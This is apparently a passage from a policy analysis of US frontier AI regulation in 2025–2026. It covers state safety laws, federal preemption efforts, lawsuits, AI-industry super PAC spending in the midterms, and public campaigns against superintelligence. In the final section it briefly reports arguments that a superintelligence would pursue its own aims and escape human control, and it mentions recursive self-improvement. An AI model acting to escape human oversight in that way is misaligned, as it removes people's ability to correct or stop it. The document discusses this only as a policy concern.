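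Frontier developers are private companies, and states have long regulated product safety, consumer protection and the treatment of employees. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, and all of them want customers there. State rules may also bring some benefit to the armed forces, since the Pentagon uses versions of the same models, but states cannot control how soldiers use them.

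### What the three laws require

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for finding and reducing the most severe risks of its models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
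| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026 |

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of breaking a published promise may be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

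California and New York mostly hold a developer to a plan it wrote itself. The plan can be weak, and officials may not find out if the developer doesn't follow it. Illinois addresses the second problem by requiring someone outside the company to check. Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026) calls this a higher bar than the other two states' disclosure rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026).

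The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, who may be lenient with a company that pays them. Two California bills address this problem. In their original 2025 versions, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state, and SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models.

These laws go further than Biden's reporting duty in one respect, because much of what developers disclose is public. But unlike CAISI, states cannot test models on classified systems, and none of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

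### Two defeats in Congress and an executive order

Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws through Trump's main tax and spending bill, which at one stage included a ten-year moratorium on them. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail.

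The second attempt, through the defense bill, failed that December. Four days after negotiators released a compromise without preemption, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He argued that 50 sets of rules are hardest on start-ups, that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. According to the text in Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he gave agencies several ways to act without Congress:

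- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband program, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission had the same 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
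- After the Commerce Department published its list, the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law. He told them it should not override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or states' own use of AI, but he made no such exception for catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's list also had to cover laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, which could include all three frontier laws.

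### What the order achieved in its first year

The order had led to no court ruling against a state AI law by late November 2026. The Justice Department's task force took its first major action in April, when it joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Colorado's 2024 law was meant to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring, and it was the only state law Trump had criticized by name. After the department joined the case, the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge decided whether to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

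Colorado then replaced the law before any court ruled. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, mainly requires that people be told when AI is in use. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hurried the change, but Polis, a Democrat, was already worried about the original law's effect on innovation when he signed it two years earlier, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

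The Federal Trade Commission missed its March deadline and published a proposal for comment on 1 July. Under the proposal, federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no power to do this. Even if the commission is right, its argument concerns laws that change a model's output, so it would not apply to a duty to publish a safety plan or report an accident.

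The threat to withhold broadband money from states over their AI laws has lasted longer than planned. About $21 billion remains of a $42.45 billion program, and in early September 2026 the Commerce Department had not yet said which states' AI laws would disqualify them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that states were still waiting for guidance at the end of the month. New Hampshire alone has nearly $200 million at stake. The uncertainty may discourage some legislators from passing AI laws, but it also annoys members of Trump's party, and two Republican senators signed a letter demanding the guidance.

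The White House had more success with a letter to fellow Republicans than with any of these legal tools. In February 2026 it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This kind of pressure depends on legislators caring what the White House thinks, so it is unlikely to work in California, New York or Illinois. It also did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

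### The lawsuits that could reach safety laws

The federal argument about interstate commerce looks fairly weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the farmers it affected were in other states. A law that treats in-state and out-of-state AI developers alike would have a similar defense.

Free speech is a more serious threat. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and argued that the state was unlawfully compelling it to speak. A judge refused to suspend the law and xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the outcome for other laws depends on how strict a test the appeals court applies:

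- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, a state needs a compelling reason for the law and must show that a narrower one would not work. Few disclosure laws would be safe.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which the first judge used, the state needs a substantial interest in the information.
- Under the rational basis test, which California wants, a reasonable link to a legitimate goal is enough.

A broad ruling for xAI could undermine the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Those laws might still survive a test that AB 2013 fails, because preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason to demand information than helping customers choose a product. The Illinois audits might also be easier to defend in court than requirements to publish plans, if judges saw them as inspections instead of speech.

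xAI filed this case itself, so it would continue even if Trump withdrew his order. Courts have not made such challenges easy. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not decide whether the ban was constitutional.

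### Would differing state rules hold companies back?

The technology industry objects most to the cost of following many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The industry's super PACs also fought over preemption in the 2026 elections.

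That estimate is not strong evidence. About $561 billion of it, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster AI adoption, and that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The 131 laws also cover far more than frontier models.

The better argument is that companies may face laws they cannot follow at the same time. Matt Schruers, who leads the association, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. He also warned that states could define AI products differently, and that some services might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). State laws also face a democratic objection. If every developer follows California's law because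 the market is too large to leave, California's legislators are in effect making policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

These arguments are weaker for frontier laws than for state AI laws in general. Only three states have frontier laws, and a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of their requirements. The three laws are also similar enough that a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a company that reports an incident to both California and New York within 72 hours normally meets both states' deadlines. Compliance would take more work if ten more states each required a different kind of audit.

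State officials mostly reply that they acted because Congress did not. Illinois state representative Daniel Didech said a robust federal law on catastrophic risk would be better than 50 different state laws, but that federal inaction had left states "with no choice", according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of issues like deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. He argued that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

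The two sides largely agree that a good federal law on frontier AI would be better than many state laws. They disagree about whether states should have to give up their own laws before knowing how good the federal one is. In September 2026, nearly half of the country's attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI immediately without overriding state laws (Steele, 2026, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*).

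### Trading state rules for federal ones

In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for Congress to adopt. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the CAISI bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the states more than the White House had, in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI models. Their draft of 4 June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have put stronger duties on developers than any state had.

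Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the discussion draft's requirements. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan. Licensed independent auditors with full access to company records, staff and systems would check every six months that developers were following their plans. Before releasing a model, developers would also have to disclose which risks they had assessed and what they had done about them.

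The plan would have to cover foreseeable risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The draft counts such harm if a model helps someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack, or takes harmful action on its own without meaningful human oversight. A binding federal duty would therefore cover loss of control.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or 73% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. CAISI would get $300 million over three years, about ten times its current yearly funding.

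Under the draft, states could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years they could not pass or enforce laws aimed at its development. That would probably have suspended the main duties in all three frontier laws. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge other state laws in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Some safety advocates also thought the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

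The draft set an expiry date to make the freeze easier to accept. But unless Congress renewed them, the federal transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time as states got their powers back.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting duty. The bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In November Trahan published an outline of a different version.

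| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states would lose | Laws aimed at developing AI models, for three years | Power to put new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Only laws weaker than the federal one |
| What states would keep | Laws on the use of AI | General laws, rules for users of AI, protections for minors, and their own purchasing | All of that, plus any stronger law |

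The July bill overrides fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but it still overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of the three frontier laws. Trahan's outline would instead make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she might go ahead without him.

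A federal minimum would please most state officials but offer the industry much less, because companies would have new federal duties and could still face stricter ones in any state. Judges might also struggle to decide which law is stronger. If Congress required audits every six months, for example, Illinois's yearly audit would look weaker, unless it examined risks that the federal audit left out.

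Trahan's version has better prospects in the new Democratic House than before the election, but it would still need Republican votes in the Senate and could face a veto. States can act without waiting for Congress. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill next session, this time as a state senator.

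## What did AI super PACs achieve in the 2026 elections?

Many of the candidates backed by AI super PACs in the 2026 elections won, but most of those would probably have won anyway. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Two rival groups from the AI industry used them to try to influence who would sit in Congress, which may decide whether state laws on frontier AI survive. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules for developers. Together they spent about $117 million, according to the most complete press count.

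### Who paid, and what did they want?

Leading the Future launched in August 2025, modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward allies and punish critics in both parties. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, started a few months later as a counterweight.

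| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Arm for Democratic candidates | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republican candidates | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Leading the Future's central super PAC collects the network's money and passes it to the party arms. It sent $10 million to each in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Voters in Republican primaries therefore see ads from American Mission, whose name gives no hint of its ties to the AI industry. Public First's network has the nonprofit at its center, so outsiders know less about its donors. It had raised $80 million by the end of June. Scripps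 News attributes half of its donations to Anthropic, but a count from early July included only one $20 million gift from the company, apparently because Anthropic gave again later that month.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their spending suggests. Their dispute is largely about how strict a federal law must be to justify preempting state laws. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, calls for a "broad, national, consistent framework" and denies being against state laws. His network supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, after Governor Kathy Hochul weakened its penalties and reporting duties. Public First wants transparency from frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes preemption. But Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural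 if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, entered the elections in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Two Democratic operatives founded it, and its backers include union members and AI safety researchers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Meta also set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

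### Why the win rates mislead

The best count comes from a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried just after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

Tech Influence Watch, a tracker based on Federal Election Commission filings, shows a lower total: AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals probably also include state races and issue ads, which do not count as spending on a federal candidate.

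Leading the Future looks more successful, but it mostly chose candidates who were likely to win. In May it announced $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Fox News (2026) described its candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma as front-runners, and Trump had endorsed its candidates in all three states.

Contested general elections are a better test. Press accounts name five candidates the network supported in such races. Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, kept his seat. Three Republicans lost: Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina and the House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Lori Buckhout in North Carolina. The fifth, Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi, was in one of the two uncalled races. The network's candidates won one of the four decided races, while at least 40 of its other 43 candidates won.

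What matters is how many more candidates won because of the money:

extra wins = actual wins − wins expected without the money

Nobody knows how many of the network's candidates would have won without its help. As a rough example, if each of the five in contested races had a 50% chance without that help and each of the other 43 had a 90% chance, the network could expect 5 × 0.5 + 43 × 0.9 = 41.2 wins without spending anything. Its candidates won 41 races, or 43 if they also won the two uncalled ones. That record is consistent with the spending having had almost no effect on who won.

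Four results are also too few to show that the money hurt, and the three losers were Republicans in a bad year for their party. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Public First's lower win rate has a similar explanation, because several of its losing candidates were Republicans too.

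Money spent on a primary in a safe seat could still matter, because the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Public First had lost only one of its 11 races. But both groups backed many incumbents, who rarely lose primaries, as Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, pointed out in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

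A candidate's win also does not prove that voters liked a network's policies. American Mission's first ad supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who later won his primary. The ad called him a "Trump conservative" and did not directly mention AI. Candidates do not always adopt the positions of the networks that support them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First also ran ads for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails for AI.

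### The race against Alex Bores

Nearly half of what the two networks spent on primaries went to one race, the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose one of the candidates, Alex Bores, as its first target. Bores was a state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes him as a candidate who was not close to leading the field and who gained attention from being attacked.

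Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups raised the total in his favor to $19.2 million, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of AI money. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but Lasher had the support of Hochul and the retiring congressman, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million into Lasher's campaign. Counting Bloomberg's money with Leading the Future's spending, the two sides had about $18 million and $19 million. The attacks may have caused Bores to lose, or the publicity may have brought him closer to winning.

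Leading the Future did see a leading author of AI safety law kept out of Congress. This is a loss for frontier AI governance because an experienced author can write a bill and negotiate its details, while an ordinary supporter mostly contributes a vote. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, as Rogelberg reported, pledged to pursue the same regulation. On election night he told both "big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from them.

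The victory also cost the network future donations. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again.

### South Carolina, California and Colorado

The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina's Senate race. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in the last weeks of the campaign. Trump had chosen her for the race and won the state by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as caring more about the president's data center than the cost of living, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).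 Andrews won and will be the state's first Democratic senator in more than two decades.

In this race, $4.8 million was not enough to elect a candidate whom voters associated with the AI industry. It is less clear that this association caused her defeat. The money arrived because she was already in trouble, and Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas and Ohio. Andrews's technology agenda included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Voters who disliked data centers did not necessarily have an opinion on how developers should test frontier models.

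Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had strongly pro-AI records. This is weak evidence that those records contributed to their losses, because most Republicans who won may have similar records.

Two of Public First's candidates had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, won a House seat, and Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 AI law, won in Colorado's 8th District after making state AI regulation central to his campaign. Rutinel's victory is more informative because he took a competitive seat from a Republican, whereas San Francisco was never likely to elect one. The results show that writing an AI law need not end a political career, though neither proves that Public First's money was decisive. The new Congress will also have two members who know AI regulation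 well.

Public First's money may have mattered most in North Carolina. Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, won a contested primary in March with more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. Bloomberg described a narrow win, while Miller and colleagues wrote that she "sailed" to victory. If the race was close, Public First's network may have saved a well-placed ally for a fraction of what it spent on Bores.

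### Why both networks stayed out of close general elections

Both networks largely withdrew after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. According to figures from the same analysis in HR NEWS (2026), Public First had spent $1.1 million on general elections by 26 October. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, 31% of it on competitive races, although it reported having $34 million in cash.

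Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. An ad can backfire if the opponent makes an issue of who paid for it, as Andrews did. Leading the Future's donors were also having doubts, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First had a more popular message than Leading the Future but spent even less on general elections, so unpopularity cannot fully explain the focus on primaries. Both networks also had practical reasons to prefer primaries. Fewer people vote in them, and those voters cannot choose between candidates by party, so an ad can influence a larger share of them. Leading the Future thought its spending was more effective in primaries because it could make candidates known and influence their approach to AI early, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent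 $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

In a close general election, by contrast, a few million dollars hardly stand out. The Republicans' main Senate super PAC spent more than $558 million and lost the five races it spent most on. Networks that want allies in both parties also take a risk when they help one party win a seat that could decide control of Congress. This would explain why the two networks behaved similarly despite their opposite aims.

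Guardrails Alliance was less cautious. It spent more than $1 million opposing Flint in Montana and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. Flint's defeat fits the national swing against Republicans, but that swing cannot explain Gomez's. His race is therefore one of the better signs that a small pro-regulation group can help defeat a candidate, though he may have been vulnerable for other reasons.

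### Military AI was missing from the campaign

Neither large network seems to have campaigned on autonomous weapons, AI in targeting or human control of nuclear weapons. Their stated aims concern civilian rules and touch on military competition only in relation to China. Leading the Future opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), and Public First supports chip export controls.

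Public First backed Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. This is the closest link between the super PACs and military AI governance, but the bill seems more like CAISI's tests of frontier models than a limit on what armed forces may do.

Public First did not campaign on military AI, even though Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over autonomous weapons and surveillance at the time. Public First wants Republican allies, and asking them to restrict Hegseth's use of AI would have made them much harder to win over. Leading the Future's donors have even less reason to raise the subject. One of them, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces, and OpenAI has its own agreement with the Pentagon. The military agenda therefore had no large election fund of its own. It may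 still benefit from the new Democratic majorities, but AI super PACs did little to create those.

### Does Anthropic's money compromise the safety side?

Some critics see the contest as one between two parts of the industry. Citation Needed's *Networks* suggests that the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business. Strict rules can be easier for a large company to follow than for a new competitor, and chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic was also preparing to go public in 2026, so it had a lot of money at stake. Because Public First Action does not have to name its donors, voters cannot tell who else funds it.

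Anthropic replies that it gave the money on condition that nobody use it on elections. A $20 million gift was for educating the public about AI policy. But a gift that pays for education frees other donations for campaigns, which weakens the condition. Public First also has other donors, who Carson says include employees of OpenAI and Google.

The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is reasonable, but the laws at issue only partly support it. The RAISE Act and SB 53 put their main duties on large developers like Anthropic, so they do little to keep out start-ups. Without Public First, candidates like Bores would have faced Leading the Future with much less help. If Public First supported a rule that Anthropic opposes, or backed a candidate who did, that would be better evidence of the network's independence.

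Anthropic's spending has a political downside, even if its motives are good. Lasher could dismiss both networks as serving company interests, although one supported much the same regulation as he did. Kovacevich also thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. He comes from the industry, and other companies had their own reasons to oppose those laws, but he may be right that each side's spending encourages the other's. Guardrails Alliance has union backers, so it may be harder to dismiss as a company's tool, but it has far less money.

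### Does the spending frighten legislators?

When Bores conceded, he said that very powerful people had chosen to make an example of him, according to HR NEWS. If his defeat deters other legislators, Leading the Future could get results without winning many races. A state representative who expects millions of dollars in attack ads may never introduce a bill. This effect is hard to measure, because there is no count of the bills that legislators decided not to write. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) described spending on this scale as enough to end careers. Congress passed a major cryptocurrency law after Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, which is an encouraging precedent for the AI industry.

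Public events suggest that the threat had limited force. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found candidates who wanted AI safety rules "far from silenced" after the June primaries. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat only one candidate, Bores, so a single case supports the threat. Anyone considering writing an AI law also has the examples of Wiener and Rutinel, who wrote AI laws and won. By election day, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress will fear those voters more than the industry's money.

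Public First's spending also reduces the risk of sponsoring a bill, because sponsors can now expect help if the industry attacks them. Bores lost despite that help, but it made attacking him expensive. State legislators may remain easier to intimidate, because few of them can expect as much help as Bores received in Manhattan.

Leading the Future can influence a law through access to legislators as well as through fear. A federal AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for the network pointed out after the election, so the network can block or weaken a bill with the support of a minority of senators. Its spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to gain access to these senators than as an attempt to change who wins. Republicans from states like Oklahoma and Louisiana could ask for weaker rules in return for giving Democrats the votes they will need.

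## Did public campaigning on superintelligence make up for the government's retreat?

Public campaigning did not replace the federal duties on frontier developers that ended in 2025. By early December 2026, no campaign had won a binding federal limit on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Campaigners helped get the leading developers to discuss a slowdown openly, but a serious security breach probably did more.

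### A book, a statement and some small marches

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals the AI models they train end up with, and that a superintelligence built this way would pursue its own aims and people would be unable to stop it. They want governments to agree on an international halt.

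The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute organized both the Statement and a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the new text calls for a global ban instead.

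The signatories were unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reports that the signatories included religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. The Statement had more than 15,000 signatures on its first day, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and later passed 50,000.

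The text is short enough for people who agree on little else to sign it, but it does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or which training runs a government should stop in the meantime. Biden's reporting duty was far more modest but had a threshold that officials could apply.

Religious leaders also made appeals, though not always about superintelligence. In May 2025, days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor.

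Protests outside AI companies stayed small.

| Date | San Francisco march or rally | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | Each company should pause if the others do |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 400 | The same |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | Dozens | A pause, and a global treaty on advanced AI |
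| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | More than 100 | A ban on recursive self-improvement |

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads the group Stop the AI Race, claimed that the March event was the largest AI safety protest in US history up to then, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the group's single demand is for the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. A chief executive would give up little by agreeing, since the promise has no effect until rivals join.

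Other protesters asked for more. In February 2025 the group Stop AI demanded that OpenAI close and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. In September 2026 marchers urged San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

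The November rally took place on the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion. It was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted the company to lobby for a complete ban, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Later that day, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance and police arrested four of them (KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). In New York, protest organizers feared instead that workers' retirement savings would suffer if an AI bubble burst (Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*).

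A few activists went on hunger strike. In 2025, Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic, and Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office. Their strikes did not lead either company to pause. In November 2026, Elliot Callender began another strike at Anthropic. He wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement and spend its money lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

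### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

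The letter asks for much less than the Statement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the letter asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's view that "at some point in the future" the world will need to pace AI progress.

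These signatories build the models, so they are harder to dismiss as uninformed than marchers or celebrities. Many also own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But signing did not commit their companies to anything, and an executive who expects pressure for rules has good reason to prefer rules that apply to every competitor.

### Are people worried about superintelligence?

Most Americans oppose superintelligence when asked about it directly, but the two polls that asked most directly did not come from independent pollsters. The Future of Life Institute published one of them with its Statement. A summary posted under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 64% did not want superhuman AI developed until it is proven safe, and that 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The 64% includes people who would welcome superintelligence once they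 thought it was safe. The 5% is less informative, because few people would defend anything described in those words.

Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. The definition was useful because Trump ordered agencies that same month to start calling all AI "super intelligence". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of those surveyed opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

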